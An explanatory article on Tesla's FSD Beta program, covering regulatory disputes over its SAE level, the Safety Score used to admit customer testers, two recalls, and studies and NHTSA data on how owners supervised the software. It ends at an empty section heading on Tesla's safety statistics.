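# Tesla's FSD Beta: testing self-driving software with customers on public roads

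## The October 2020 launch and the rules it was tested under

Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta was the test version of Tesla's software for steering, braking and navigating on city streets. Starting in October 2020, Tesla installed it in cars driven by its employees and customers, who used it on public roads and had to watch it constantly and correct its mistakes. Tesla renamed it FSD (Supervised) in spring 2024. Other developers of self-driving software usually had trained, paid staff test it under state permits. Tesla had private owners do part of the testing and maintained that the permit rules did not apply.

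Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced on October 12, 2020, that the first release would go to a small number of "expert & careful drivers". He did not explain how Tesla would pick them, as Engadget noted in *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' beta releases to some drivers on October 20th* (2020). Owners began posting about the update on October 22. Tesla North collected their messages in *Tesla 2020.40.8.10 Software Update* (2020), and several came from people already active online as Tesla enthusiasts. The account Tesla Owners Silicon Valley wrote that Tesla had invited it to share its experiences on social media.

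Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, kept a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, and an extension could guide the car along a highway from on-ramp to off-ramp. FSD Beta handled much more of an ordinary trip. According to Tesla's release notes, it changed lanes off the highway, chose between forks to follow the navigation route, steered around other vehicles and objects, and turned left and right. Tesla warned in the same notes that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". It told owners to keep their hands on the wheel, pay extra attention, not become complacent and be ready to act immediately, especially at blind corners, at intersections and in narrow spaces.

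These owners had bought the FSD option, some of them years before it offered any of these features. Tesla raised the price by $2,000, to $10,000, in the week after the launch. Tech Brew's *Tesla Releases New Automated Driving Features in Beta* was already reporting criticism of Tesla for using untrained customers as testers.

### Levels, permits and safety drivers

Regulators and engineers classify such systems on a scale from 0 to 5 that the engineering body SAE International publishes as J3016. The version in force for most of the period, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), divides driving into steering, speed control, and noticing and responding to what is on the road. It separates these from the "fallback", which means taking over or bringing the car to a safe state when something fails or conditions go beyond what the system can handle.

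At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, while the driver supervises it throughout and handles anything it doesn't detect or respond to. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request. At Level 4 the system also handles situations in which a Level 3 system would need a person to take over, so nobody needs to supervise. Ars Technica (2021), comparing Tesla's software with the driverless taxis Waymo was running around Phoenix, pointed out that the taxis were Level 4.

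Developers aiming at Level 4 normally began with a safety driver, a trained employee or contractor who sat at the wheel of the company's car and corrected its errors. In California they needed a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). By January 2022 more than 60 companies held one, and only a handful of them could run cars without a safety driver, according to the journalist Andrew Hawkins in *California is ‘revisiting’ Tesla’s Full Self-Driving beta in light of ‘dangerous’ videos*. Permit holders had to report every crash, however minor, and how often a human took control from the software (a disengagement). They had to report crashes on public roads even when a human was driving, and the state published the reports, according to Claims Journal in *California DMV Reviewing Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

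Tesla had a California permit for testing with a driver, and 32 registered vehicles, but it did not count FSD Beta as testing under that permit. It reported no disengagements for 2020. The Deep Dive's *Documents Reveal Tesla Admits FSD Not Autonomous, To "Remain Largely Unchanged"* quotes Tesla's explanation that it had tested no vehicles "in autonomous mode" on the state's public roads. Tesla continued to report no test miles for years after the launch, according to *Tesla Posts Sixth Year of Zero CA Test Miles* in Mexico Business News.

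### The test loop

The fullest account of how the testing worked comes from notes that Miguel Acosta, head of the DMV's autonomous vehicles branch, took during a call with Tesla on March 9, 2021. The California DMV (2021) released them after a public records request. Together with Musk's public messages they describe a cycle:

1. Tesla's own staff drove a new version before customers received it.
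2. The owner accepted a warning, and the car downloaded the version over Wi-Fi.
3. The owner chose a destination, the software drove, and the owner supervised.
4. When the software erred, the owner took over. Tesla logged failures and deactivations, collected video of them, and labeled and sorted the events. Participants could also send comments by email or letter.
5. Tesla's engineers used this material to improve the software and sent out the next version as an over-the-air update.

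Tesla had told the DMV that drivers would need to step in in some situations where the system gave no alert, according to a passage reprinted in Muscle Cars & Trucks. A driver who waited for an alert would therefore sometimes act too late.

Outsiders could confirm some of this. The updates arrived, owners filmed the results, and DMV staff saw demonstrations. In one demonstration, in November 2020, the DMV said the car could not safely complete the whole driving task on its own. The account of steps four and five comes from Tesla. Acosta's notes record what the company's representatives told him and don't indicate that his staff examined footage or logs. They also don't show what share of disengagements produced usable video, or how much a given clip changed the next version.

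Tesla told the DMV that participants had driven just over 153,000 miles with the feature by March 2021, or about 186 miles for each of the 824 cars then in the program. The notes don't include the number of disengagements. CJ Moore, speaking for Tesla's engineers, said that moving to higher levels of automation would take something like one or two million miles per driver intervention. The whole group had driven less than a sixth of the lower figure, so even a record with no interventions could not have shown that the software was close to that level.

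Tesla changed how it prepared testers as the group grew. In 2020 it called each participant who was not an employee, described how the car would behave and confirmed that the person understood the driver's responsibilities. For the March 2021 expansion, it was making a video to replace the calls. It also planned to take referrals from existing participants and to vet newcomers using insurance data recorded by their cars. This vetting was a forerunner of the Safety Score, which Tesla introduced that September.

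### Level 2 or Level 4?

California's power to demand permits and reports depended on the software's SAE automation level. In a letter of November 20, 2020, Tesla told the DMV that the feature, which it called "City Streets", continued to "firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability". Tesla said the software could not recognize or respond to some things, including road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads. The DMV then asked whether Tesla would relax its requirement that drivers supervise the software once every customer had the feature. Tesla replied on December 14 that it expected no change that would shift responsibility for the whole driving task to the system, and that the final release would also be Level 2. It said "true autonomous features" would follow later, with whatever permits they needed. Electrek quoted the reply at length in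 *Tesla’s communications with DMV over Full Self-Driving are released*.

The DMV accepted this after demonstrations and after consulting experts at the University of California, Berkeley. In April 2021 Acosta wrote to Tesla to confirm their shared understanding that the feature was Level 2 and that anything at Level 3 or above would need a permit before it went on public roads.

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, rejected that conclusion in JURIST's *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (2021). They relied on section 8.2 of J3016, under which a feature's level "corresponds to the feature's production design intent" and a feature designed for Level 4 does not drop to Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it during road tests. As evidence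 of Tesla's intent, they cited its website, where the company described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". They also pointed to published videos in which owners appeared to operate their cars as if they were validating a Level 4 system.

How owners use FSD Beta does not change its level under SAE International's J3016 standard. The standard assigns the roles of human and machine based on the system's design and the instructions to the user, regardless of how well the user performs. In its example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on is still the driver. By the same rule, an owner who lets FSD Beta run unchecked through an intersection is still the driver of a Level 2 system, but is performing that role badly. The 2026 revision of J3016 keeps this principle.

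Design intent is harder to settle. Tesla's best reply comes from the same section 8.2, which describes levels in its heading as "Assigned, Rather than Measured" and lets the manufacturer define the intent. Levels also apply to individual features, so a company may sell a Level 2 feature while it develops a Level 4 one. If Tesla meant the production version of City Streets to be Level 2, as it wrote in December 2020, then the test version was also Level 2 and the sentence about test drivers does not apply. The long list of hazards that the software could not recognize is also consistent with Level 2, since SAE's description of that level includes limited detection. Level 3, which Widen and Koopman offered as an alternative, is a poor fit for a system that might fail without asking the driver to take over.

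Tesla had also told the DMV that the FSD option was "representative of SAE L2", as The Car Guide reported in *Tesla Admits Full Self-Driving is Just Level-2 Autonomy*, and according to Acosta's notes from March 2021, the company placed itself "firmly in L2". The two professors overreached in suspecting that Tesla had deliberately left its wording open to interpretation and in writing that they could find no unambiguous statement that the beta was at Level 2.

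But Tesla's reply depends on what the company intended, and it gave two accounts of that. In December 2020, the month of the second letter, Musk said in an interview that he was "extremely confident" of reaching Level 5, which means driving anywhere without human help, by the end of 2021. When the DMV asked about such messages, Moore answered that Musk's tweet did not match engineering reality. J3016 has no rule for a manufacturer whose chief executive and lawyers describe the same program differently. Tesla had the stronger case on the wording of the definitions, provided that its lawyers' account was true.

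California law gave critics an argument that depended less on SAE's wording. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, made it in Robohub's *California’s AV testing rules apply to Tesla’s “FSD”* (2022). He agreed that FSD Beta functioned as driver assistance, but called it an automated driving system by aspiration, and argued that the state's testing law covers such systems while they are still unfinished. The legislature had written rules for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver on board, and those rules would apply to nothing if the driver's supervision were enough to take a car outside the law. Smith also noticed that the argument from section 8.2 had a gap, because the edition of J3016 that the DMV's regulations then cited did not contain the sentence about test drivers. In its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) for new rules, the California DMV turned to the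 April 2021 edition, which contains that sentence.

The critics disagreed about the remedy. The statute allows a manufacturer to designate people other than employees and contractors as test drivers, and Smith thought selected customers could qualify. Widen and Koopman read the regulations to mean that designees may drive only the manufacturer's cars, not their own. On their reading, the owners were not testing, and Tesla had deployed autonomous vehicles to the public without the separate permit that deployment requires.

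In January 2022 the DMV's director, Steve Gordon, told a state senator that the department was revisiting its decision, citing recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, federal investigations and the opinions of outside experts. The department brought in consultants, including Smith, and Tesla complained that they were biased, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Gives Demo to California DMV Probing Self-Driving Claims*. In the end, the state did not treat the cars as autonomous. Instead, it pursued Tesla over its advertising, which Widen and Koopman had warned was misleading if Tesla denied any Level 4 intent. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) announced a ruling that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misled the public. The department's case also cited as a false claim about the product the "no action required" sentence,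 which the two professors had used as proof of what Tesla was building.

### Nondisclosure terms and the number of testers

With no disengagement reports, outsiders depended on what drivers chose to show. In September 2021 the news site Motherboard revealed that early testers had accepted a nondisclosure agreement. Jalopnik observed in *Tesla Does Away With The NDA On FSD Beta Footage* that many had plainly ignored it, since videos of the software doing well and badly were easy to find and Tesla had not had them removed. Musk said of the agreement in an interview that "we probably don't need it", and on October 11 he indicated that Tesla had dropped the terms with version 10.2.

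The next day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that investigates vehicle defects, wrote to Tesla about reports that the agreement restricted participants from sharing information that made the software look bad, or from speaking about it with certain people. NHTSA relies on drivers' complaints to find defects, and its chief counsel, Ann Carlson, called any agreement that might discourage such complaints "unacceptable" (NHTSA, 2021). She added that even limits on public posts hampered the agency.

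The letter came with a formal order that gave Tesla until November 1 to produce the agreements it had made with employees and other participants, explain how people had accepted them, and state whether ordinary Autopilot users were under similar terms. A company officer had to sign the answers under oath, and a late or incomplete response could cost Tesla up to $22,992 a day. Claims Journal (2021) reported that NHTSA sent a second letter the same day, asking how Tesla was choosing new testers and how many people had applied.

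Published figures for the size of the group before that expansion count different people. Ars Technica reported a few dozen owners at the launch. In December 2020 Tesla told the DMV that it had added 88 participants, 25 of them from outside the company. In March 2021 the group had 824 cars in 37 states, 753 driven by employees and 71 by others. Tesla said it would reach about 1,600 within days, and Musk had tweeted that a tenfold increase would follow, to some 16,000 cars. That increase had not happened by late September, when Widen and Koopman gave the number as "about 2,000 beta testers", a reported figure for which they named no source. They quoted this figure alongside Tesla's earlier phrase about a "small handful of non-employee drivers", as if all 2,000 were customers, although employees had driven more than nine in ten of the cars in the March count.

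## The Safety Score and the opening to all buyers, 2021 to 2022

Tesla had invited its first testers, but from September 2021, owners who had bought the FSD option could ask to join. Early on September 25, Tesla began sending out an update that put a request button on the car's touchscreen, according to Tesla North's *Tesla 2021.32.22 Software Update Debuts FSD Beta Button, 'Safety Score'* (2021). A week earlier, Musk had explained that Tesla would use the button to ask owners for permission to assess their driving, Inverse reported.

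To request FSD Beta, the owner pressed a button and ticked three boxes, whose text appears in Jalopnik's *Tesla Is Now Ranking Drivers With A 'Safety Score'*. In the first, the owner consented to Tesla collecting and reviewing driving data linked to the car's identification number. In the second, the owner accepted responsibility for staying alert with hands on the wheel, and acknowledged that FSD Beta "does not make my car autonomous". In the third, the owner acknowledged that Tesla could revoke access at any time. Tesla then received data on the previous 30 days of driving and scored the car for at least seven more days. If the score was high enough, the car received FSD Beta as a software update.

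Owners could check their score, from 0 to 100, in Tesla's phone app. Tesla's *Safety Score Beta* describes the score as an estimate of how likely a person's driving is to lead to a collision, and adds that most drivers should expect 80 or above.

### How Tesla calculated the score

The original version had five factors, and Tesla still lists their definitions and weights on its page of earlier Safety Score versions. In the table below, "g" is the acceleration of gravity, and braking at 0.3g means slowing by about 6.7 mph in one second. The last column, calculated from Tesla's formula, gives the score for a day on which one factor was at its maximum and the other four were at zero.

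| Factor | What Tesla measured | Maximum counted | Multiplier per unit | Score at the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warnings (F) | Warnings per 1,000 miles | 101.9 | 1.014495 | 49 |
| Hard braking (B) | Time braking above 0.3g, as a percentage of time braking above 0.1g | 7.4% | 1.127294 | 78 |
| Aggressive turning (T) | Time turning above 0.4g, as a percentage of time turning above 0.2g | 17.1% | 1.019630 | 94 |
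| Unsafe following (U) | Time less than 1 second behind the car ahead, as a percentage of time less than 3 seconds behind, at 50 mph or more | 60% | 1.001444 | 99 |
| Forced Autopilot disengagement (D) | 1 if it happened, 0 if not | 1 | 1.317958 | 95 |

In a forced disengagement, Autopilot shut off after three audio and visual warnings to a driver who had let go of the wheel and become inattentive. It then stayed off for the rest of the trip.

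Tesla combined the factors into a Predicted Collision Frequency (PCF), its estimate of collisions per million miles:

PCF = 0.682854 × 1.014495^F × 1.127294^B × 1.019630^T × 1.001444^U × 1.317958^D

It then converted the result into a score:

Score = 115.382324 − 22.526504 × PCF

Tesla said it derived the formula by statistical modeling from 6 billion miles of data from its cars. Because the factors are exponents, their effects multiply, so each additional percentage point of hard braking raises the predicted collision rate by 12.7%.

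For a driver with no recorded events, every exponent was zero and the PCF was 0.682854, which gave a score of 115.382 − 15.382, or 100. A perfect score therefore corresponded to about two predicted collisions every three million miles.

A driver with 3% hard braking and one forced disengagement would have a PCF of 0.682854 × 1.127294³ × 1.317958, or about 1.289, nearly twice the first driver's rate. The score would be 115.382 − 29.043, or 86.3. The braking alone would give a score of 93.3, and the disengagement alone 95.1.

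Tesla calculated a score for each day and averaged up to 30 days, giving more weight to days with more miles.

### What the score selected for

Testers would have to supervise the software, but the Safety Score mostly measured how they drove without it. Tesla excluded events that occurred while Autopilot was steering or in the three seconds afterward, so an owner could reach a score of 100 without turning Autopilot on.

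Forced disengagement was the only factor that concerned supervision, and it occurred only after a driver had failed to respond to three warnings. A driver could keep both hands on the wheel, receive no warnings and still be slow to notice that the car was turning into the wrong lane. The penalty was also small: one forced disengagement in a week of otherwise perfect driving, with equal mileage each day, left an average score of 99.3. Tesla scored the car rather than the driver, so the score combined the driving of everyone who used it.

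Some of the Safety Score's weights were poorly suited to city driving. Following too closely lowered the score by at most 1.4 points, and Tesla didn't measure it below 50 mph. Speeding and hard acceleration did not affect the score. A Reddit user quoted in Business Insider's *Tesla's new software update can grade your driving skills* reported a score of 92 after they "gunned it at all green lights". Tesla later added factors for driving above 85 mph and for driving late at night.

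Some owners complained that using Autopilot lowered their scores, according to autoevolution. This may be because the formula measured hard braking as a share of the driver's own braking. If Autopilot did most of the gentle braking, a few hard stops by the driver made up a larger share of the rest. Autopilot could also raise a score, because its miles counted toward the total used to calculate collision warnings per 1,000 miles. Neither effect depended on how well the owner supervised Autopilot.

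On the day the score appeared, Koopman objected that calling it a safety score was misleading. He said it was a risk score based on correlations, as insurers' scores usually are, and that correlation is not causation. Missy Cummings, director of the Humans and Autonomy Lab, asked whether Tesla had consulted any human factors engineers, since the ways people abuse such metrics were well documented. Teslarati reported that Tesla planned to use the score to set premiums at its own insurance business.

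Correlation can be enough for an insurer, which needs to know which customers are more likely to crash but not why. The correlation becomes less reliable when people know the formula and want the reward, because they can change what the car records without driving more safely. One owner wrote that he had reached a score of 95 by running yellow lights, rolling through stop signs, not braking for a cyclist who crossed against a red light, and circling the block a few extra times before going home. Jalopnik said such posts might be jokes but pointed out that the behavior would raise a score. The extra laps would add gentle braking and make hard braking a smaller share of the total. Business Insider had not confirmed the claims about yellow lights and stop signs, and reported that the user who made them later posted a 99 "after driving like grandma all weekend".

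Consumer Reports tried the system on its own Tesla Model Y. Kelly Funkhouser, its head of automated and connected vehicle testing, said her team kept exceeding the hard-braking limit, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Safety Score system could result in unsafe driving*. The magazine thought the score could tempt drivers to cheat and make roads less safe. In CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021), a Tesla owner conceded that the complaints had some basis but thought, from his own driving and other owners' posts, that the score had notably increased safe driving overall. Both could be right about different drivers, and neither had collision figures. Tesla later fixed one of the bad incentives by no longer counting braking for a yellow light if a car with its newer computer detected the light.

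The argument for the score was that some screening was better than none. Tesmanian, a site that follows the company, wrote that Tesla needed it to limit testing to very careful drivers who could step in immediately. The education company DeepLearning.AI partly agreed in *Only Safe Drivers Get Self-Driving*, calling it a good idea to restrict risky features to the safest drivers, provided the score was well designed, but reckless to recruit customers to test unproven technology at all. If Tesla was going to use customers, choosing those with fewer predicted collisions was probably better than admitting them in order of application. But this is a weak argument for using customers instead of trained staff, and it holds only while the required score excludes a meaningful number of people.

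### Growth and two recalls

At first, Tesla required a perfect score. Musk said that about 1,000 owners would receive version 10.2 from October 8, according to SlashGear's *Elon Musk Reveals How Many "Perfect" Tesla Drivers Will Get Next FSD* (2021). Two weeks later, a faulty update led to a more exact count of the group.

Tesla released version 10.3 late on Saturday, October 23. According to Tesla's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), the update broke communication between two chips in the car's computer if one of them had been in a low-power state while the car was parked. The software that interprets the camera images then ran less consistently and could misjudge the speed of other vehicles. Cars gave false collision warnings, and some braked hard for no reason, risking a rear-end collision. The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta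 Update* quotes drivers who called the update "terrifying" and "almost undrivable".

Complaints reached Tesla on Sunday morning. Within hours it canceled the update for cars that had not installed it, and on affected cars it either turned off collision warnings and automatic emergency braking or restored earlier software. By that evening its engineers had reproduced the fault, found the cause and written a fix, which they tested overnight. Tesla began sending out the fix on Monday morning, about a day and a half after the original release, and decided on Tuesday to declare a recall. By Friday, October 29, all but 17 of the 11,704 affected cars had the corrected software or a later version.

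In an amended filing in December, Tesla told NHTSA that the recall covered 11,728 cars and that the last of them had the fix by November 12. The company had received 39 customer reports and knew of no crashes or injuries. The recall total includes only cars that ran the faulty version. The whole test group may have been somewhat larger, since Tesla had stopped the update before every car installed it.

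Tesla could reverse the mistake this quickly because it could update every car wirelessly, but that was also how the fault had reached more than 11,000 cars within hours. Tesla's staff normally drove new versions first, but they had missed this fault, which appeared only after a car woke from particular parked modes. The temporary remedy also left some owners driving without working emergency braking for a time. Releasing the update to a few hundred cars first and waiting a day would probably have exposed far fewer people to the problem.

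Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2022), dated January 26, reported that FSD Beta was in nearly 60,000 cars in the United States, up from a couple of thousand in the third quarter of 2021. The next day Tesla filed a second recall, covering 53,822 cars.

This recall concerned a feature that worked as Tesla had designed it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a "rolling stop" setting let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph without stopping. The car did this only if the owner had the setting turned on, every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less, the view was clear enough, and the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it made a full stop.

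The setting that let cars enter certain intersections without stopping had been in the software since its first release on October 20, 2020. NHTSA was concerned that this could raise the risk of a collision. Tesla met the agency to discuss the setting on January 10 and 19, 2022, and decided on January 20 to disable it with an update due in early February. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or complaints connected with the setting, and that Musk wrote "there were no safety issues".

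Owners reported false braking within a day, but according to Tesla, none had complained about rolling stops in 15 months. Many human drivers also make rolling stops, and the car made them only if the owner had allowed them in the settings. Customer testing was good at finding faults that frightened or annoyed the person in the car, but much less likely to reveal a risk that the owner found convenient and that fell partly on other people at the intersection. Tesla changed the rolling-stop feature after meetings with the regulator, and by then the setting had spread from a few dozen customers' cars to tens of thousands.

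### Opening to every buyer

Tesla gave the software to its first Canadian customers in March 2022. In April it said in its *Q1 2022 Update* (2022) that it aimed to reach every US buyer of the option by the end of the year. Musk said that month that more than 100,000 people were enrolled. According to Electrek, when an investor asked for data such as miles driven per intervention, Musk declined to give any and suggested joining the program instead.

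By mid-September, Tesla had released FSD Beta to more than 160,000 owners in the United States and Canada and lowered the required score from 100 to 80, MobileSyrup reported. Under the original formula, a score of 80 corresponds to 1.57 predicted collisions per million miles, 2.3 times the rate for a perfect score. Tesla had told owners that most drivers should reach 80, so the score requirement now excluded only a minority. Applicants also needed to have driven 100 miles with Autopilot, which gave them some practice with automation but did not show that they had supervised it well.

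Musk announced the end of the screening on an earnings call on October 19. He said that safety with the car in FSD mode was "significantly greater" than without it, and called this "a key threshold for going to a wide beta", according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript* (2022). He gave no figures in that statement. The people using FSD Beta until then had mostly passed the Safety Score, and their corrections were part of the safety record he was describing. Even with better figures, that record could not show how the unscreened drivers about to be admitted would do. Musk also said on the call that the software was not quite ready to have no one behind the wheel, as quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Expects Full Self-Driving Beta Wide Release for North America in Q4* (2022), so drivers still had to supervise it.

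On November 24, Musk wrote that anyone in North America who had bought the option could now request FSD Beta from the car's screen (Reuters, *Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta now available to all in North America*, 2022). The option cost $15,000 by then, according to InsideEVs' *Any Tesla Driver Can Now Join Full Self-Driving Beta*. Tesla had dropped both the minimum score and the requirement to drive 100 miles on Autopilot. ArenaEV quoted an owner who received the software with a score of 68. Under the original formula, a driver with that score has about three times the predicted collision rate of a driver with a perfect score.

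Tesla kept one check on owners who had already joined. In release notes from that month, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Update 2022.36.15 (FSD 10.69.3)* (2022), Tesla warned that it would suspend FSD Beta on a car after five forced disengagements, including any caused by another driver of the same car. Forced disengagements had been the only part of the original Safety Score that concerned supervision. The score had been meant to keep risky drivers out of the beta, but Tesla now used forced disengagements to penalize repeated inattention on public roads.

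Tesla's *Q4 and FY 2022 Update* (January 2023) reported that about 400,000 customers had access to FSD Beta, nearly everyone in the United States and Canada who had bought the option. Some of them may rarely have used it. The wide release also allowed Tesla to record $324 million in fourth-quarter revenue from money customers had already paid, with nearly $1 billion more to follow as it delivered further updates.

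## Owners as safety drivers: the criticism, the studies and the crash record

By January 2023, about 400,000 customers could use FSD Beta, acting as safety drivers without having trained for the job. Critics argue that people have trouble staying attentive when they supervise a machine. A driver watching software steer has little to do until it makes a mistake, and may then have only a second or two to notice and correct it. As the software improves, mistakes become rarer, so the driver gets less practice at catching them and has more reason to stop paying attention.

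In February 2021, when FSD Beta was still limited to a small group, National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) chairman Robert Sumwalt wrote to NHTSA that "humans generally perform poorly in the role of monitor" and that a system which works reliably for long periods can make its user complacent. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not order them. Sumwalt's letter, *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), drew on five crashes, one with a prototype and four with driver assistance. The board had found the driver distracted in all five. Sumwalt also wrote that Tesla was testing highly automated technology on public roads "with limited oversight or reporting requirements".

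His successor, Jennifer Homendy, took the complaint to Musk that October. She wrote that releasing the software to customers undercut Tesla's statements about putting safety first, according to AP's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021). Tesla had not responded to the board's recommendations from four years earlier to restrict where Autopilot could run and make sure drivers paid attention. Gizmodo quoted her calling the name "Full Self-Driving" "misleading and irresponsible".

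SAE International's J3018 guidance covers road tests of Level 3 to Level 5 prototypes with a test driver on board, including how developers should select, train and oversee that driver. It did not apply to FSD Beta because Tesla classed the software as Level 2, although the owner's task was similar to a test driver's.

Owners could read and accept Tesla's warnings, but nobody asked the pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers nearby for their consent. Other companies' tests with trained safety drivers also involve people who never agreed to take part. However, California's permits and published reports gave the public some say over those tests and some knowledge of them.

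Employing a safety driver does not guarantee attention either. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first fatal crash of a test vehicle controlled by an automated driving system still in development. The NTSB found that Uber's operator was distracted, that Uber had turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them, and that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests.

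The Tempe crash weakens the argument that a paid driver will always do better than an owner. It also shows the danger of relying on one person's attention. After the crash, Uber worked with Volvo to keep the car's emergency braking active during tests. An employer can also put a second person in the car, limit shifts and review footage of its drivers. Tesla could warn its customers or suspend their access, but it could not manage them as staff.

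### Tesla's reply

Tesla maintained that the driver stayed in charge. It told the NTSB that limits on where a system may operate did not apply to Level 2 driver assistance, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use. Years later, Tesla wrote in *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, that "the driver retains full responsibility for supervising the driving environment". It said cameras and steering-wheel sensors enforced this, with warnings that escalate until the car slows to a stop.

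Tesla also argued that a large fleet will encounter many situations that most drivers may never meet, which it uses to train the software. Owners drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in 2025, far more than a few hundred employees could have driven. The company also maintained that the software and an attentive driver together crash less often than a driver alone, so withholding the software would lead to more deaths.

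Making the driver responsible establishes who is accountable for a crash, but it does not make the driver more likely to prevent one. The argument from scale is stronger because rare events do require many miles. A Tesla's cameras can film an odd intersection while a human drives, but only a car running the software shows how the software handles it. That need for many miles does not by itself justify leaving the drivers untrained. The third claim would answer much of the criticism if true, which depends on the crash statistics.

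### What owners told researchers

The largest interview study of these drivers came from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users over Zoom, asking whether and why they switched the automation off, and when it switched itself off. They recruited participants on Reddit, Discord, YouTube, Tesla forums and similar sites. Some 82% of participants used both Autopilot and FSD Beta, and the rest had only Autopilot. Participants were 91% male, and 30% were engineers.

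Many owners described correcting dangerous errors. One said the car started to turn toward a woman in a crosswalk when the light turned green. Another turned the software on while stopped at a rural railroad crossing, and the car began to accelerate toward a moving train. Owners also took over for less serious reasons, such as embarrassment at the car's hesitation, an impatient driver behind them, or a spouse who refused to ride with the software on.

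Many of these takeovers were precautionary. Nordhoff and De Winter pointed out that some may have been unnecessary, because nobody can know what the car would have done next. Disengagements were a main source of data for Tesla's testing, but one could mean that the software had nearly caused a collision or that the owner was in a hurry.

Several owners said they avoided the software when they were tired, in heavy traffic or around pedestrians. One used it only where they would feel comfortable training a brand-new driver. This caution was sensible, and it also means the miles driven with the software were not a random sample of driving. Others described the system's attention checks as a hazard, because tugging the wheel to prove they were holding it could accidentally switch off the steering in the middle of a curve.

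In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) re-examined 99 of these interviews using the philosophical idea of "meaningful human control". This is the idea that people should remain morally responsible for what an automated system does. One of its conditions, called tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, for example by braking when the driver wants it to brake. They searched the transcripts for words about driving tasks near words such as "safe" or "trust", then judged by hand whether the car had done what the driver wanted.

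In all 37 passages where drivers described feeling unsafe, the car had not done what they wanted. The same was true in 13 of the 54 passages where drivers reported feeling safe. Some felt safe because they could take over easily. One said they had "never felt unsafe", although the car sometimes braked too late for a stop sign and they had to brake themselves. Others assumed that the car knew better. A confident driver may therefore be ready to take over, or may have begun to defer to the software. These are counts of passages rather than people, some of the passages concern Autopilot, and the search missed drivers who used other words.

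A smaller American study, *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026), looked at how owners learned to supervise the software. The researchers interviewed 17 people between March and July 2024, around the time Tesla dropped the word "Beta". They recruited participants through social media and referrals and gave each a $30 gift card. Fifteen participants used the software for at least 90% of their driving.

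None of the reported accounts involved formal training. "There's no instruction booklet that comes with FSD," one participant said, and ten of the 17 named YouTube as a source of information. One described supervision as having "almost 2 sets of drivers", because he had to watch both the traffic and the car's reaction to it. He also said he had fallen asleep on the highway for a few seconds. Another said drivers could "zone out" and forget they were driving, and a third felt nervous when returning to manual control.

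One participant's experience closely matched the critics' prediction. He said that at intersections he had crossed a hundred times, the car behaved the same way 98 times and then did something different "out of the blue." Some owners learned from experience where the software tended to fail, but others had to relearn its behavior after each update.

All three papers rely on volunteers' accounts of their own behavior. People who join Tesla forums and agree to an hour's interview probably know more about the software than the average buyer, and may be more careful with it or fonder of it. Drivers could not report hazards they never noticed. The interviews show that lapses of attention and dangerous errors both happened, and that many owners worked hard at supervising, but not how often the lapses or errors occurred. None of the researchers compared owners with trained safety drivers.

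### NHTSA's 75 crashes

NHTSA published the most detailed official count in April 2024, when it closed an investigation of Autopilot. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA classed 75 of them as FSD Beta crashes.

| Period | Crashes examined | FSD Beta crashes | Fatal FSD Beta crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
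| January 2018 to August 2022 | 446 | 15 | 0 |
| August 2022 to August 2023 | 510 | 60 | 1 |
| Total | 956 | 75 | 1 |

The fourfold rise between the two periods does not show that the software got worse, because Tesla had opened FSD Beta to hundreds of thousands more people in the meantime and the agency had changed its method. The agency analyzed video, data logs and crash recorders in depth for the earlier crashes, but relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts for the later ones, with video and logs for only some of them.

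NHTSA would have needed the miles owners drove with FSD Beta in the same periods to turn the 75 crashes into a rate, and the document gives no mileage. It would also have needed a complete list of crashes. Tesla learned of crashes mostly through wireless signals that cars sent when they fired their airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices, and NHTSA calculated that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Tesla could also miss a crash if the car had no cellular connection or the crash broke its antenna. The number of FSD Beta crashes in these years was therefore probably higher than 75, by an unknown amount.

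The review is more informative about supervision, although its evidence comes from Autopilot. In 109 crashes where a Tesla hit something in its path, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact. In a partly different set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had satisfied Tesla's attention checks. The figures describe how supervision fails but can't show how often, because NHTSA examined only crashes and could not count the times when a driver looked up and braked in time.

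### Tesla's safety statistics

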